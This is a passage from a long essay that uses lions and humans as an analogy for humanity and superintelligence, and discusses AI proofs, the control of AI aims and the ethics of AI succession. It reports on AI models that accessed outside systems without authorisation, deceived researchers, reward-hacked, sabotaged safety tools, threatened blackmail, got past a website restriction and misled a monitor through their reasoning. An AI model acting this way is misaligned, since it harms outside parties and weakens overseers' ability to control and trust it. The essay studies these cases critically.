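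One of Deutsch's examples suggests that being able to understand something in principle may help little. He has a friend who would like to speak Mandarin and whose brain is capable of it, but who never will because he doesn't want it enough to learn it. Likewise, even if people could understand a superintelligence's plan after forty years of study, that would be little use if they had to approve it within days. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and can't total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch attributes this to culture and knowledge rather than hardware. Even if he is right, these people can't judge a proposal about quantum computing now, and nearly everyone would be in the same position with a proposal from a superintelligence.

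Deutsch does identify a real difference between us and ants, though. No amount of teaching would get an ant to understand infection, whereas a child can learn about it in an afternoon. We can at least learn what a new word means and ask for something different as a result.

### Proofs that people can check but not yet explain

Mathematics is a good test of how far this ability extends, because AI systems have proved things that people could not. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

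The conjecture is about maps that send each point in space to another point by polynomial formulas, which use only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two different points close to any given point to the same place, then it never does so for points farther apart either. The counterexample satisfies the condition but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

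Anyone who remembers school algebra can check those three points, but seeing how anyone could have found the formulas is much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao writes that the construction looks like "a massive miracle" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted on his blog What's new the day after the announcement. A general polynomial of the same degree has 120 coefficients to adjust, but 1,329 unwanted terms had to cancel.

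Other people had already found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote in terms he found easier. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, *A*, *B* and *C*, so three starting points can lead to it: *A* × *BC*, *B* × *AC* and *C* × *AB*. If one of these pairs changes very slightly, the factors also change only slightly, so it stays clear which linear factor was on its own. The map therefore never sends two neighbouring points to the same destination. The last step is to show that a suitable slice of these pairs has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation, but says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

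So mathematicians went from an apparent miracle to a nearly complete explanation within about a day. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations, which suggests that an AI restricted to answering questions would be much more useful to us than the humans of the fourth memoir were to the ants. But *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, still leaves part of the result unexplained. It uses simple properties to explain which combinations of variables appear in the formulas, but not why they have those coefficients.

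The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to follow. The hypothesis limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved it, and released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the organisations responsible for Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

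Alpöge did not publish an explanation in ordinary language. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the written version has about 60,000 pages, after Alpöge had admitted that his earlier figure of over 250,000 was a joke. Reading it at ten pages a day would take more than sixteen years. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

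This looks like the gap Deutsch describes, which is one of speed and memory. Alpöge guesses that most of the proof is unnecessary. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, writes that mathematicians have not yet found a new kind of mathematics in the proof, and compares it to the deep search that the computer Deep Blue used to win at chess. Zador isn't a mathematician, and it is too early to be sure. But so far there is no sign that the proof contains an idea people can't grasp, and mathematicians are trying to understand it. Hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

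Bad writing accounts for some of the difficulty. Quanta Magazine reports that in August Alpöge used Claude to write a paper of nearly 100 pages on a geometry problem, and that another mathematician called it "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge agreed. Better writing could bring a different problem. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, observes that human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful step, which help readers see where to slow down. An AI could remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. An AI that explained a plan for the economy this smoothly could do more damage, since readers might approve the plan without noticing a doubtful step.

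### Getting what you asked for

Mathematicians could rely on a proof they hadn't understood because they had stated precisely what they wanted and had a program to check that they had got it. An ant can do neither, but people can't do this for most of what they want either. For example, nobody can define "a good future for humanity" in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

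Even mathematicians asked for slightly the wrong thing. De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that many of them are deeply unhappy with the recent AI results, partly because a proof used to give its readers the ideas that make a theorem true. Tao had warned in August that a computer might soon verify a proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. When he tried to write down what mathematicians want from solving problems, he had to revise the goal four times. He started with solving as many problems as possible, then added that the solutions should be correct, that people should be able to understand them, that other mathematicians should absorb them, and finally that they should become part of the standard theory of the subject. Mathematicians hadn't needed to spell this out before, because progress on one of these goals usually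 brought progress on the others.

It would be surprising if the same thing did not happen with wishes about health, work or government, where people's aims are much vaguer.

Unlike the ants in the memoirs, though, the mathematicians noticed what was missing and can now ask for shorter proofs and better explanations.

### What the lions could have asked for

Lions presumably want prey, water, territory and safe cubs. They also want strange males to stay away, because males that take over a pride often kill its cubs. If the first humans had promised lions all of this, they might have fenced off some land, stocked it with antelope and kept every strange male out. The lions would have been well fed but, after some generations, badly inbred, as they are in some small reserves today. No lion could have worked out that keeping strange males out had caused the problem.

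Lions would have done better to ask humans to stay off their land and leave their prey alone. This request would have prevented most of their losses, and lions could have made it without understanding ploughs or wire snares, because it involves only things they already deal with. A weaker party may therefore be able to ask for protection even when it can't imagine most of what the stronger one could do for it.

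If lions had asked people to keep off their land and leave the antelope alone, the request would not have protected them from disease. In 1994 canine distemper killed about a third of the lions in the Serengeti. The virus probably came from dogs in the villages around the park, so it could have reached the lions even if people had done everything they asked. Vets later vaccinated thousands of village dogs, which lions could not have thought to request.

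If the lions had got what they asked for, there would be far more of them today, living much as their ancestors did, with the same hunger, injuries and dead cubs. They would not have known what they had escaped, or that humans could have treated some of their diseases. Until distemper broke out, they would have had little to complain about by their own standards.

People could similarly ask a superintelligence to keep the Earth habitable and leave them in charge of the planet. Unlike lions, they could also ask what they had forgotten to mention. They would then need to understand the answer and be able to change the request after the superintelligence had started work.

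## What changes when the weaker party builds the stronger

Lions had no part in making humans, whereas AI developers design, train and test their systems, and many people think this difference defeats the comparison. Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces intelligent machines. He thinks this matters more than any doubt about whether intelligence explains human power. He is still worried about AI, and put the chance of a catastrophe in which it permanently disempowers humanity by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

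Being the maker could give humans several advantages. Developers might give a system good aims, teach it human ideas, look inside it or switch it off. They can leave out the drives that evolution gave to animals, and they release their systems into a world that already has courts and police. Some of these advantages have held up much better than others in the past two years.

### Choosing a system's aims

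Developers decide what to reward in training, but the system may end up aiming at something else. One reason is that they usually have to reward a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go with what they want. Carlsmith describes a system that got points for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human ratings, learned to move its hand so that it only looked like it was grasping an object. Such mistakes are easy to fix in weak systems but get harder to prevent as systems improve, because people want capable systems to find solutions nobody had thought of, and some of those solutions will satisfy the proxy without doing the job.

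Even with a perfect measure, a system can learn the wrong goal. Suppose every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit. A system that learns to look for green arrows will score as well as one that learns to look for exits, until a maze has its arrow somewhere else. Evolution selected for passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. In a simulated world that Carlsmith mentions, creatures that hid from predators in trees evolved such a strong attachment to the trees that, once past breeding age, they would starve rather than leave.

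Recent evidence suggests that developers can strongly influence a system's aims but can't set them exactly. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of an experimental model that had learned to cheat at programming exercises. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this.

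In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The company found that the models were reckless, because they kept trying to finish the exercise when this could do harm, and that they tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Claude Mythos 5, the worst case, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in the incident with clearer signs that it was not in one, it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when they made the evidence unmistakable.

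Anthropic then measured how much training could help by comparing two versions trained from the same half-trained model. One was the released version, and the other had received more exercises in respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the model was rewarded only for giving up. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (most biased reasoning), the half-trained model averaged about 5.2, the released version 4.1 and the version with the extra exercises 2.8.

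The company could have had some of this benefit from the start. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises of this kind and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. It found no single cause for the biased reasoning, which had been getting rarer in its models before anyone there was tracking it closely. In a simulated version of the test, two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

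That is real progress, but Anthropic learned about the fault, and about its decline, only after the event. It would not have had to find out this way if developers could simply choose a system's aims. Anthropic seems to influence its systems as a breeder influences animals, by shaping traits it can't specify directly.

### Learning from human writing

Training on human writing gives a language model a good idea of what people mean by harm, honesty or permission, but Carlsmith argues that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Suppose developers trained agents in a world full of people, but only to get bananas. The agents might understand good behaviour better than we do, and behave well whenever we gave them bananas for it, while still caring only about bananas. Any very capable system will need to understand people, so this understanding is little evidence that it is loyal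 to them.

Human writing also contains many stories about evil machines. Claude threatened blackmail in some earlier tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic blames internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. Both sides of the debate can use this case. The models picked up unwanted behaviour from the same source that taught them human concepts, but their makers then found a plausible cause and corrected it, which lions could never do with humans.

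Shared language also lets people recognise a model's excuses. In training, Mythos 5 sometimes noticed that a shortcut went against the spirit of its instructions, then argued that it was technically allowed. People make the same kind of argument at work. A gorilla could not have followed a poacher's excuses, let alone used them to predict what he would do next.

### Inspecting, editing and withdrawing systems

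Makers can examine an AI system in ways that nobody can examine a lion or another person. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found no others as serious. It could also return a model to a particular moment, change part of its input, and watch what it did next. One research model had stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real, but it usually continued when the researchers reran it, so it may have stopped by luck.

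Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal activity means, was less useful here. It gave only weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's written statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. That falls well short of identifying a system's aims.

The model's written reasoning could also mislead. An automated monitor, also built on a Claude model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. People at Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when the company reported that its models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. Anthropic later regretted making such strong claims based on what the models wrote.

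Tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, partly because a model may recognise the test or mistake a real situation for one. According to Anthropic's October 2025 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model recognised so many of the tests in one set of extreme scenarios that the company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real ones. Mythos 5, by contrast, mistook the real world for a test.

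Developers can still refuse to release a system. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic temporarily halted some training and security tests after its own incidents.

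The ability to delay or stop a system is the clearest advantage that makers have, and lions had no such power over humans. But current systems can't yet do much to prevent it, and OpenAI only had to cancel a launch. Withdrawing a system that hospitals and banks already depended on would be far harder, even if the system didn't resist.

### Hunger, fear and rivalry

AI systems have no evolved hunger, fear or rivalry, but, as Russell replied to LeCun, power would still help them achieve almost any objective. Carlsmith observes that hardly anyone devotes their life to building a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. They seem to lack ambition partly because power is hard to get, so a system that could get it easily might behave quite differently.

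He also mentions an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps around them, and the hiders locked ramps away so that the seekers couldn't use them. The game is very simple, and its designers may have been hoping for this result, but it shows that a system can learn to seize resources without having a drive to own them.

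An optimist can still answer that evolution often favoured animals that sought power, whereas developers can train against it. Carlsmith thinks this might work. He imagines a system running an electricity grid that wrongly favours one town but never considers hacking into more computers to help. Such a system would have to perform what he calls "a delicate dance", understanding the world well enough to see that power would be useful, yet ignoring this every time.

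The 2026 incidents support the optimists in one important respect, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to avoid oversight. In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic had likewise said that it did not believe another model, Mythos Preview, had dangerous coherent goals, although it had seen the model misbehave to complete tasks. More recent case studies support the optimists less clearly. In them, Anthropic's alignment researchers describe models that went against a user's instructions for motives of their own, such as protecting another model.

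But the models in the security tests affected real outsiders without any hunger or hostility. They were trying to finish an exercise, and other people's systems were in the way. Similarly, hunters who set snares for antelope can catch lions without having anything against them.

### Human law and institutions

AI developers already have to deal with governments, whereas no law stood in people's way when they began taking lions' land. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company called the order disproportionate but disabled both models worldwide.

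Governments also test models themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute. In nine of the test's 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, and it affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without its usual safeguards.

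Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some on US government websites. In one group of cases, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and that it briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the White House then directed AI firms to secure their systems.

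All of this pressure falls on companies, not on the systems. Carlsmith illustrates how people manage others whose aims differ from their own by imagining a contractor called Bob, who only wants money for himself. Carlsmith pays Bob for his work, doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and relies on the law to discourage theft. This works quite well with an ordinary Bob, but less well if he is a brilliant hacker or very good at avoiding detection, and a superintelligence would probably be both. Carlsmith suggests using other AI systems to watch it, but a monitor can fail, as the one that accepted Mythos 5's excuses did.

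Institutions also make ordinary mistakes. In Anthropic's own tests, a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner let the models reach the internet without having to outwit anyone, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

### Copying, speed and change within months

Several differences between AI and animals make the human position worse than the lions'. Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, notes that nerve cells fire at most hundreds of times a second, while computer chips tick about ten million times faster. Light can also carry signals about a million times faster than nerves do. A machine won't necessarily think a million times faster than a person, because each step of a large network takes an enormous number of operations. But its builders can keep adding hardware, while the skull limits the size of a brain.

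When a model is copied many times, even a rare fault can occur often. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 100,000, and its copies carry out ten million tasks a day. They will do about 100 harmful things a day. A tester who checked 1,000 tasks would have only about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. Developers can correct all the copies together, which nobody can do with people, but they have to know about the fault first.

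AI systems also change within months. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. They may well have been right, but less than a year later the company was dealing with more severe behaviour than any it had previously reported, from models that did not exist when they wrote the report.

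Lions had far longer to get used to humans. Early humans lived among African animals for about two million years, slowly improving their weapons. People were already skilled hunters when they arrived in Australia and the Americas, and most of the largest animals there died out, including the American lion. Changes in climate may explain part of this, but one common explanation is that African animals had time to evolve a suitable fear of people.

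We can learn to be careful without waiting for evolution, but testing a system, agreeing on rules and building safeguards all take time, and developers may replace the system before this work is done. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in the month when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Strange intelligence

The lion case places intelligence on a single scale, with ants near the bottom, followed by lions, humans and, at the top, superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue there is no such scale. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, and to combine surprising insight with errors few people would make, even within one subject.

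They think of general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings. To give a mind a single score, someone would have to list all those goals and surroundings and decide how much each one counts. A system might score 3.56 under one model and very differently under another that is equally sensible. People tend to favour what they are good at. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but they rarely count this against their general intelligence.

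One of the models in Anthropic's incidents shows strange intelligence. It was skilled enough to break into an outside system, but after spending a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, it concluded that it was working inside a replica of the entire internet.

However, we can sometimes rank things without a single scale. Houses differ in many ways, as Carlsmith points out, but a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. A superintelligence would beat us at nearly everything, so we would not have to weigh one task against another to see that it was more capable.

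Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument matters more for the systems that come before that. There may never be a moment when AI draws level with people. A system could be dangerous because it is superb at research or persuasion while it still fails at things a child can do, so anyone who waits for "human-level" AI before taking precautions might wait too long. They warn that silly mistakes don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that a high score on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability.

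Strange weaknesses might also give people some control over a system that is otherwise far more capable than they are. Relying on these weaknesses would be risky, because the next version might not have them.

### "But AI is different"

The 2026 essay *But AI is Different* argues that people who fear AI also reject comparisons whenever they are reassuring, and gives three examples. People have controlled coerced populations for millennia, but the reply is that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any slave. Humans and chimpanzees don't single-mindedly optimise for anything, but the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system would. Today's AI doesn't improve itself without limit, because it runs short of computing power, but the reply is that a better system would find a way round that.

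The essay objects that each answer replaces a fact about the world with a claim about what enough intelligence could do. No observation of present systems could refute such a claim. The essay argues that this is why people who know the same facts can put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%. It adds that scholars with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so armchair predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

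An AI agent called Luci replied under the essay that this doubt applies equally to anyone who confidently classes AI with slaves or earlier technologies. If neither side's comparisons are reliable, it is reasonable to be very uncertain, and with so much at stake, that uncertainty favours caution. Another reader thought history can't settle some questions. For example, the fact that electricity and television did not automate all mental work is poor evidence about AI, which has a much clearer way of doing so.

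Some people argue that AI is dangerous without claiming that it is exceptional. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong and matches each with cases where a similar pattern has already done serious harm.

The complaint is equally fair against someone who appeals to lions but dismisses dogs and slaves as too unlike AI, and someone who dismisses gorillas because they didn't design us but then appeals to dogs. A difference deserves weight if the person who raises it can explain what it changes and what would count as evidence against it. "Developers can withdraw a dangerous system" meets this test, because a company could try to withdraw one and fail. "Enough intelligence will find a way round" meets it only if the speaker names the obstacle. Claude's workarounds in 2026 are some evidence for that claim if the obstacle is a website restriction,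 but hardly any if it is a shortage of chips.

### Who answers for the result

Nobody blames the apes humans descend from for what later happened to gorillas, because those apes made no decision and could not have foreseen the result. AI developers, by contrast, decide what to build, how to train it and when to release it, and some have published detailed accounts of what can go wrong.

English law on keeping dangerous animals fits this situation fairly well. Someone who keeps a lion is generally liable for the harm it does, however carefully they kept it. Someone who keeps a dog is usually liable only if they knew it was dangerous in the relevant way. An AI developer might prefer the rule for dogs, but a company that has published a report on its model's recklessness could not plead ignorance.

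Developers might defend themselves by saying that they can't fully determine a system's aims. Parents sometimes make a similar defence when their adult child commits a crime, and we often accept it because the child was free to choose and the parents didn't design the child's upbringing to produce a product. Developers do design the training, and if they know it gives them only partial control, they are responsible for releasing the system anyway. Evidence that training is imprecise therefore gives people less reason to feel reassured by having made the system, without reducing the makers' responsibility for it.

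Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5 is a small example. The company was uncertain about the exercises it left out, its tests showed only a slight difference, and it did not want to release a reckless model. It deserves some credit for publicly admitting its mistake, but the company was still responsible, and the people whose systems the model affected had no part in the choice.

Humanity as a whole is the weaker party building the stronger, but most people aren't building AI. In the lion case, the lions who decide will also lose their land. With AI, a few thousand people at a handful of companies make most of the decisions, and eight billion would live with the results. Some people outside those companies can vote for governments that regulate them, but a farmer in Malawi can't, and has about as much say in what the companies train as real lions had in the arrival of humans.

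## Whether lions would have been wrong to create humans

If lions had known what humans would do, nearly every lion would have had good reason to vote against creating them. Creating humans would have been a mistake for lions, but whether it would also have been *wrong* depends on the humans who would otherwise never have lived, on the other animals humans would affect, and on whether some lions may take such a risk on behalf of the rest.

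### A bad bargain for lions

Lions lost most of their land and numbers to humans. Vets treat some of them, and lions in zoos often live longer than wild ones, but these benefits are small compared with what the species lost.

Someone can still have a duty to accept a bad bargain. Abolition cost slave owners money, but they ought to have accepted it because the people they enslaved had a right to be free. The lions' losses gave them a reason not to create humans, but somebody else's claim could in principle outweigh it.

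Most of the losses also came late. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and any lions who agreed to its creation would have died long before humans had farms or rifles. Many of the people deciding about AI today could live to see the results, so they have a stronger selfish reason for caution than those lions had.

### Adding up everyone's welfare

An impartial view gives lions no extra weight for being the ones who decide. Under utilitarianism, the best-known impartial view, the right choice is whichever leads to the greatest total welfare, no matter who enjoys it.

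Suppose creating humans lowers lions' welfare by 90 units and gives humans 1,000. The units are invented, since nobody knows how to measure a lion's welfare against a person's. Humans and lions together gain 1,000 − 90 = 910, so creating humans is justified only if other animals lose less than 910. If they lose 400, the world is 510 better off, but if they lose 2,000, it is 1,090 worse off and the lions should not create humans, even though the humans would enjoy their lives.

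Farmed animals could easily make the total negative. About 8 billion people and roughly 27 billion chickens are alive at any moment. The humans' 1,000 units come to 125 per billion people, and the chickens would cancel the remaining 910 at a loss of about 34 per billion chickens. This would happen if an average chicken's life is a little more than a quarter as bad as an average human's life is good. That may seem likely to people who picture birds bred to grow so fast that they can hardly walk, but not to people who doubt that chickens feel very much. The doubters would still have to include pigs and farmed fish in the total.

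The answer also depends on the period over which one counts the good and harm humans do. A count that ended in 1800 would include no factory farms. By the year 3000, people may have long since given up factory farming and lived well, or they may have built far more factory farms. When deciding whether to create humans, the lions would have had to guess how things would turn out.

Adding up welfare can also count against us. IEET's *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right*, an essay from a technology-ethics institute, supposes that one superintelligence could experience more happiness than all humans put together, as one person might experience more than all the world's ants. A utilitarian might then have to tell humanity to make way for it. Anyone who defends our creation purely by adding up welfare has to accept this or explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to replacing us. Many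 people would object that this reasoning treats individuals as replaceable. It would count killing one person to make room for a slightly happier one as an improvement, which hardly anyone believes.

### Possible humans and actual lions

Population ethics is the branch of philosophy about which beings should exist and how many. On a common view in the field, failing to create someone wrongs nobody. If the lions had refused to create humans, no human would have existed to feel deprived. The lions exist whatever they decide, so they have a complaint if humans take their land. On this view, the humans' 1,000 units give the lions no reason to create them, while the lions' own 90 units count in full.

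Most people who hold this view think a couple need not have a child just because it would be happy, but would do wrong to have one they knew would live in agony. A broiler chicken, which exists only because humans do, also has a complaint if its life is bad enough.

The view is hard to apply to later generations, because the lions who suffered most were not yet alive when the choice was made. The arrival of humans changed which lions mated and when, and so changed which cubs were born. A lion that goes hungry today in a park full of snares would never have existed if its ancestors had refused to create humans. If its life is still worth living, it is hard to say how their choice made it worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

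In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller (2017) avoids the problem by starting from the principle that we should not improve our own lives when future generations would lose far more than we gain, even if our choice affects who will exist. Hardly anyone would excuse global warming on the grounds that its victims would otherwise never have been born. He then argues that people who accept this principle should also accept that we should greatly benefit future generations when we would lose comparatively little. If nearly every choice changes who will exist, he thinks, it is hard to justify caring about lower welfare but not about higher welfare. And if future harms counted but benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any far-reaching policy, since nearly all of them do some harm.

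If Shiller is right, lions who care about unborn lions can't ignore unborn humans. But the argument has a gap. Future lions will exist whatever the present lions decide, and the decision affects how well those future lions live, whereas humans will exist only if the lions choose to create them. Someone can care how future lions live, whichever ones are born, without wanting to add a new kind of creature. Similarly, a couple expecting a child should strip the lead paint from the nursery, whichever child they end up having, but they have no duty to have a second.

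The non-identity problem may hardly arise with AI. If a superintelligence came within a few decades, many of the people it harmed would be people alive today, and they would have the ordinary complaint that they had been made worse off.

### Taking the risk for others

The lions in the story decide together, but suppose that only a few of them could create humans. Each lion would have a 90% chance of gaining 100 units and a 10% chance of losing 500, so each would gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 units on average. The other lions could still object that nobody asked them. Similarly, a surgeon who performs a promising operation without the patient's permission wrongs the patient, even if the operation succeeds.

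People put one another at risk without asking, as when drivers slightly endanger pedestrians. We accept this because the danger is small, pedestrians benefit from roads too, and the law makes careless drivers pay for the damage. If humanity lost everything to a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to pay compensation or to claim it.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) thinks that plans to replace humanity fail on these grounds. Most people want their children to inherit the future, he writes, so the main ways to carry out such a plan are force and trickery. He adds that people today have no right to decide on extinction for all potential future humans. This second point is much weaker than the first, because if potential humans have a claim to exist, potential AIs may have one too, and humans would have had one when the lions were deciding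 whether to create them.

Requiring everyone's consent would also be an impossible standard, because a single lion could veto anything. Refusing to build a superintelligence can also harm people who never agreed to refuse, such as a cancer patient it might have cured. But leaving someone with a danger she already faces is different from exposing her to a new one. Elections and treaties are among the many options between unanimity and a decision by a few companies. The objection about consent is strongest when a few people decide in secret, and weaker when those at risk have a real say.

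Small changes to the facts show where the four views part:

| What would happen | Lions' own interests | Total welfare | Complaints | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lions lose 90 and humans gain 1,000 | Refuse | Create | Refuse | Refuse, unless the lions agree |
| The same, but farmed animals lose 2,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, unless the lions agree |
| Lions take the gamble above and humans gain 1,000 | Create | Create | Unclear, since lions have a complaint only if they lose | Refuse, unless the lions agree |
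| Lions gain 10 and humans gain 1,000 | Create | Create | Create, for the lions' sake | No objection |

Real history looks like one of the first two rows, depending on how much farmed animals suffer. Only total welfare could justify creating the humans who actually came, and only if those animals suffer fairly little or people eventually treat them much better. Lions who knew how history would turn out would therefore probably have been wrong to create humans, and it is hard to name anyone they would have wronged by refusing.

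### Why being glad to exist settles nothing

Many people will resist that verdict, but they owe their lives to the decision they are judging, as do their children and everyone they love. Lions and chickens are also affected by that decision and have no say in the judgment.

We can reasonably be glad that we exist, but this gladness is poor evidence about what the lions should have done. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp in 1946 would never have been born without the Second World War. She can be very glad to be alive, but it would be absurd for her to conclude that Germany was right to invade Poland. She is glad because of how things turned out for her, but whether the invasion was right depends on what it did to the people in its way.

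Nearly any history would also pass the test of gladness if it left someone reasonably happy to look back on it. If the lions had refused to create humans, today's lions might be just as pleased with that choice, if they could think about it. The test can't help anyone choose between the two decisions if both would pass.

One way to correct for the bias is to imagine not knowing which creature you will be. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a test of this kind, in which you have an equal chance of being in anyone's position. In a draw between the people and chickens alive today, you would be more than three times as likely to become a chicken as a person. Someone who is glad that humans exist might hesitate to enter that draw. However, the test doesn't settle whether the draw should also include creatures who would never exist.

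When the question is about AI, we are in the lions' position and are biased towards refusing to make way. Someone who thinks that the lions should have made way for Mozart, but that we shouldn't make way for an AI that composes better, has to explain the difference. The AI might feel nothing, or each species might be entitled to take its own side. Without some such explanation, it is inconsistent to ask lions for a sacrifice that we would never make ourselves.

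### Shiller's case for replacing humanity

Shiller argues that we should arrange our own extinction and leave our resources to artificial minds once we can build ones that could live much better lives than ours with fewer resources. He assumes that people will be able to give these minds any morally relevant feature, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unreasonable desires and ageing.

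Nobody would have to die early, because each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. Shiller rejects forcing this on people who don't want it. He leaves open whether we would have a strict duty to do it, but he calls it the good and decent thing for our species to do.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life richer. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them, and that we are very unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck. The second is that we should improve humans instead. He expects starting afresh to be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and even perfect humans would need a great deal of land and food. The third is that the world would lose variety without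 us. He thinks artificial beings could be more varied than people, and that if human existence mattered for its own sake, a token number of humans could live on in small communities, which is much how lions in fenced reserves already live.

Shiller's argument does not show that the lions would have been right to create humans, however. It applies only when people can benefit their successors with comparatively little sacrifice, and lions suffered hunger, snares and poison. It would have applied to the lions only if humans had let their numbers decline while they lived comfortably.

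The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that we could leave out the vices. Developers still can't set a system's aims exactly, so a real replacement might be much less wise and loyal than the one in the paper. Shiller recognises that some readers will treat his conclusion as proof that one of his premises is false. He warns that those who deny that machines could be conscious are in a precarious position, because they would have no answer to the argument if they changed their minds.

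Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that beings we construct could help to provide this. His argument doesn't require humans to disappear, so it would be a reason to have artificial descendants as well as children.

Kulveit suspects that people who build AI have a motive for finding such ideas attractive. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, and they want to see themselves as good people. Believing that AI is humanity's worthy heir would relieve the tension. This motive is a good reason for them to examine the belief carefully, but it does not show that the belief is false, and people who dread losing their place in the world have a motive for believing the opposite. Kulveit says he is mainly explaining why the belief spreads.

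### Christiano on good successors

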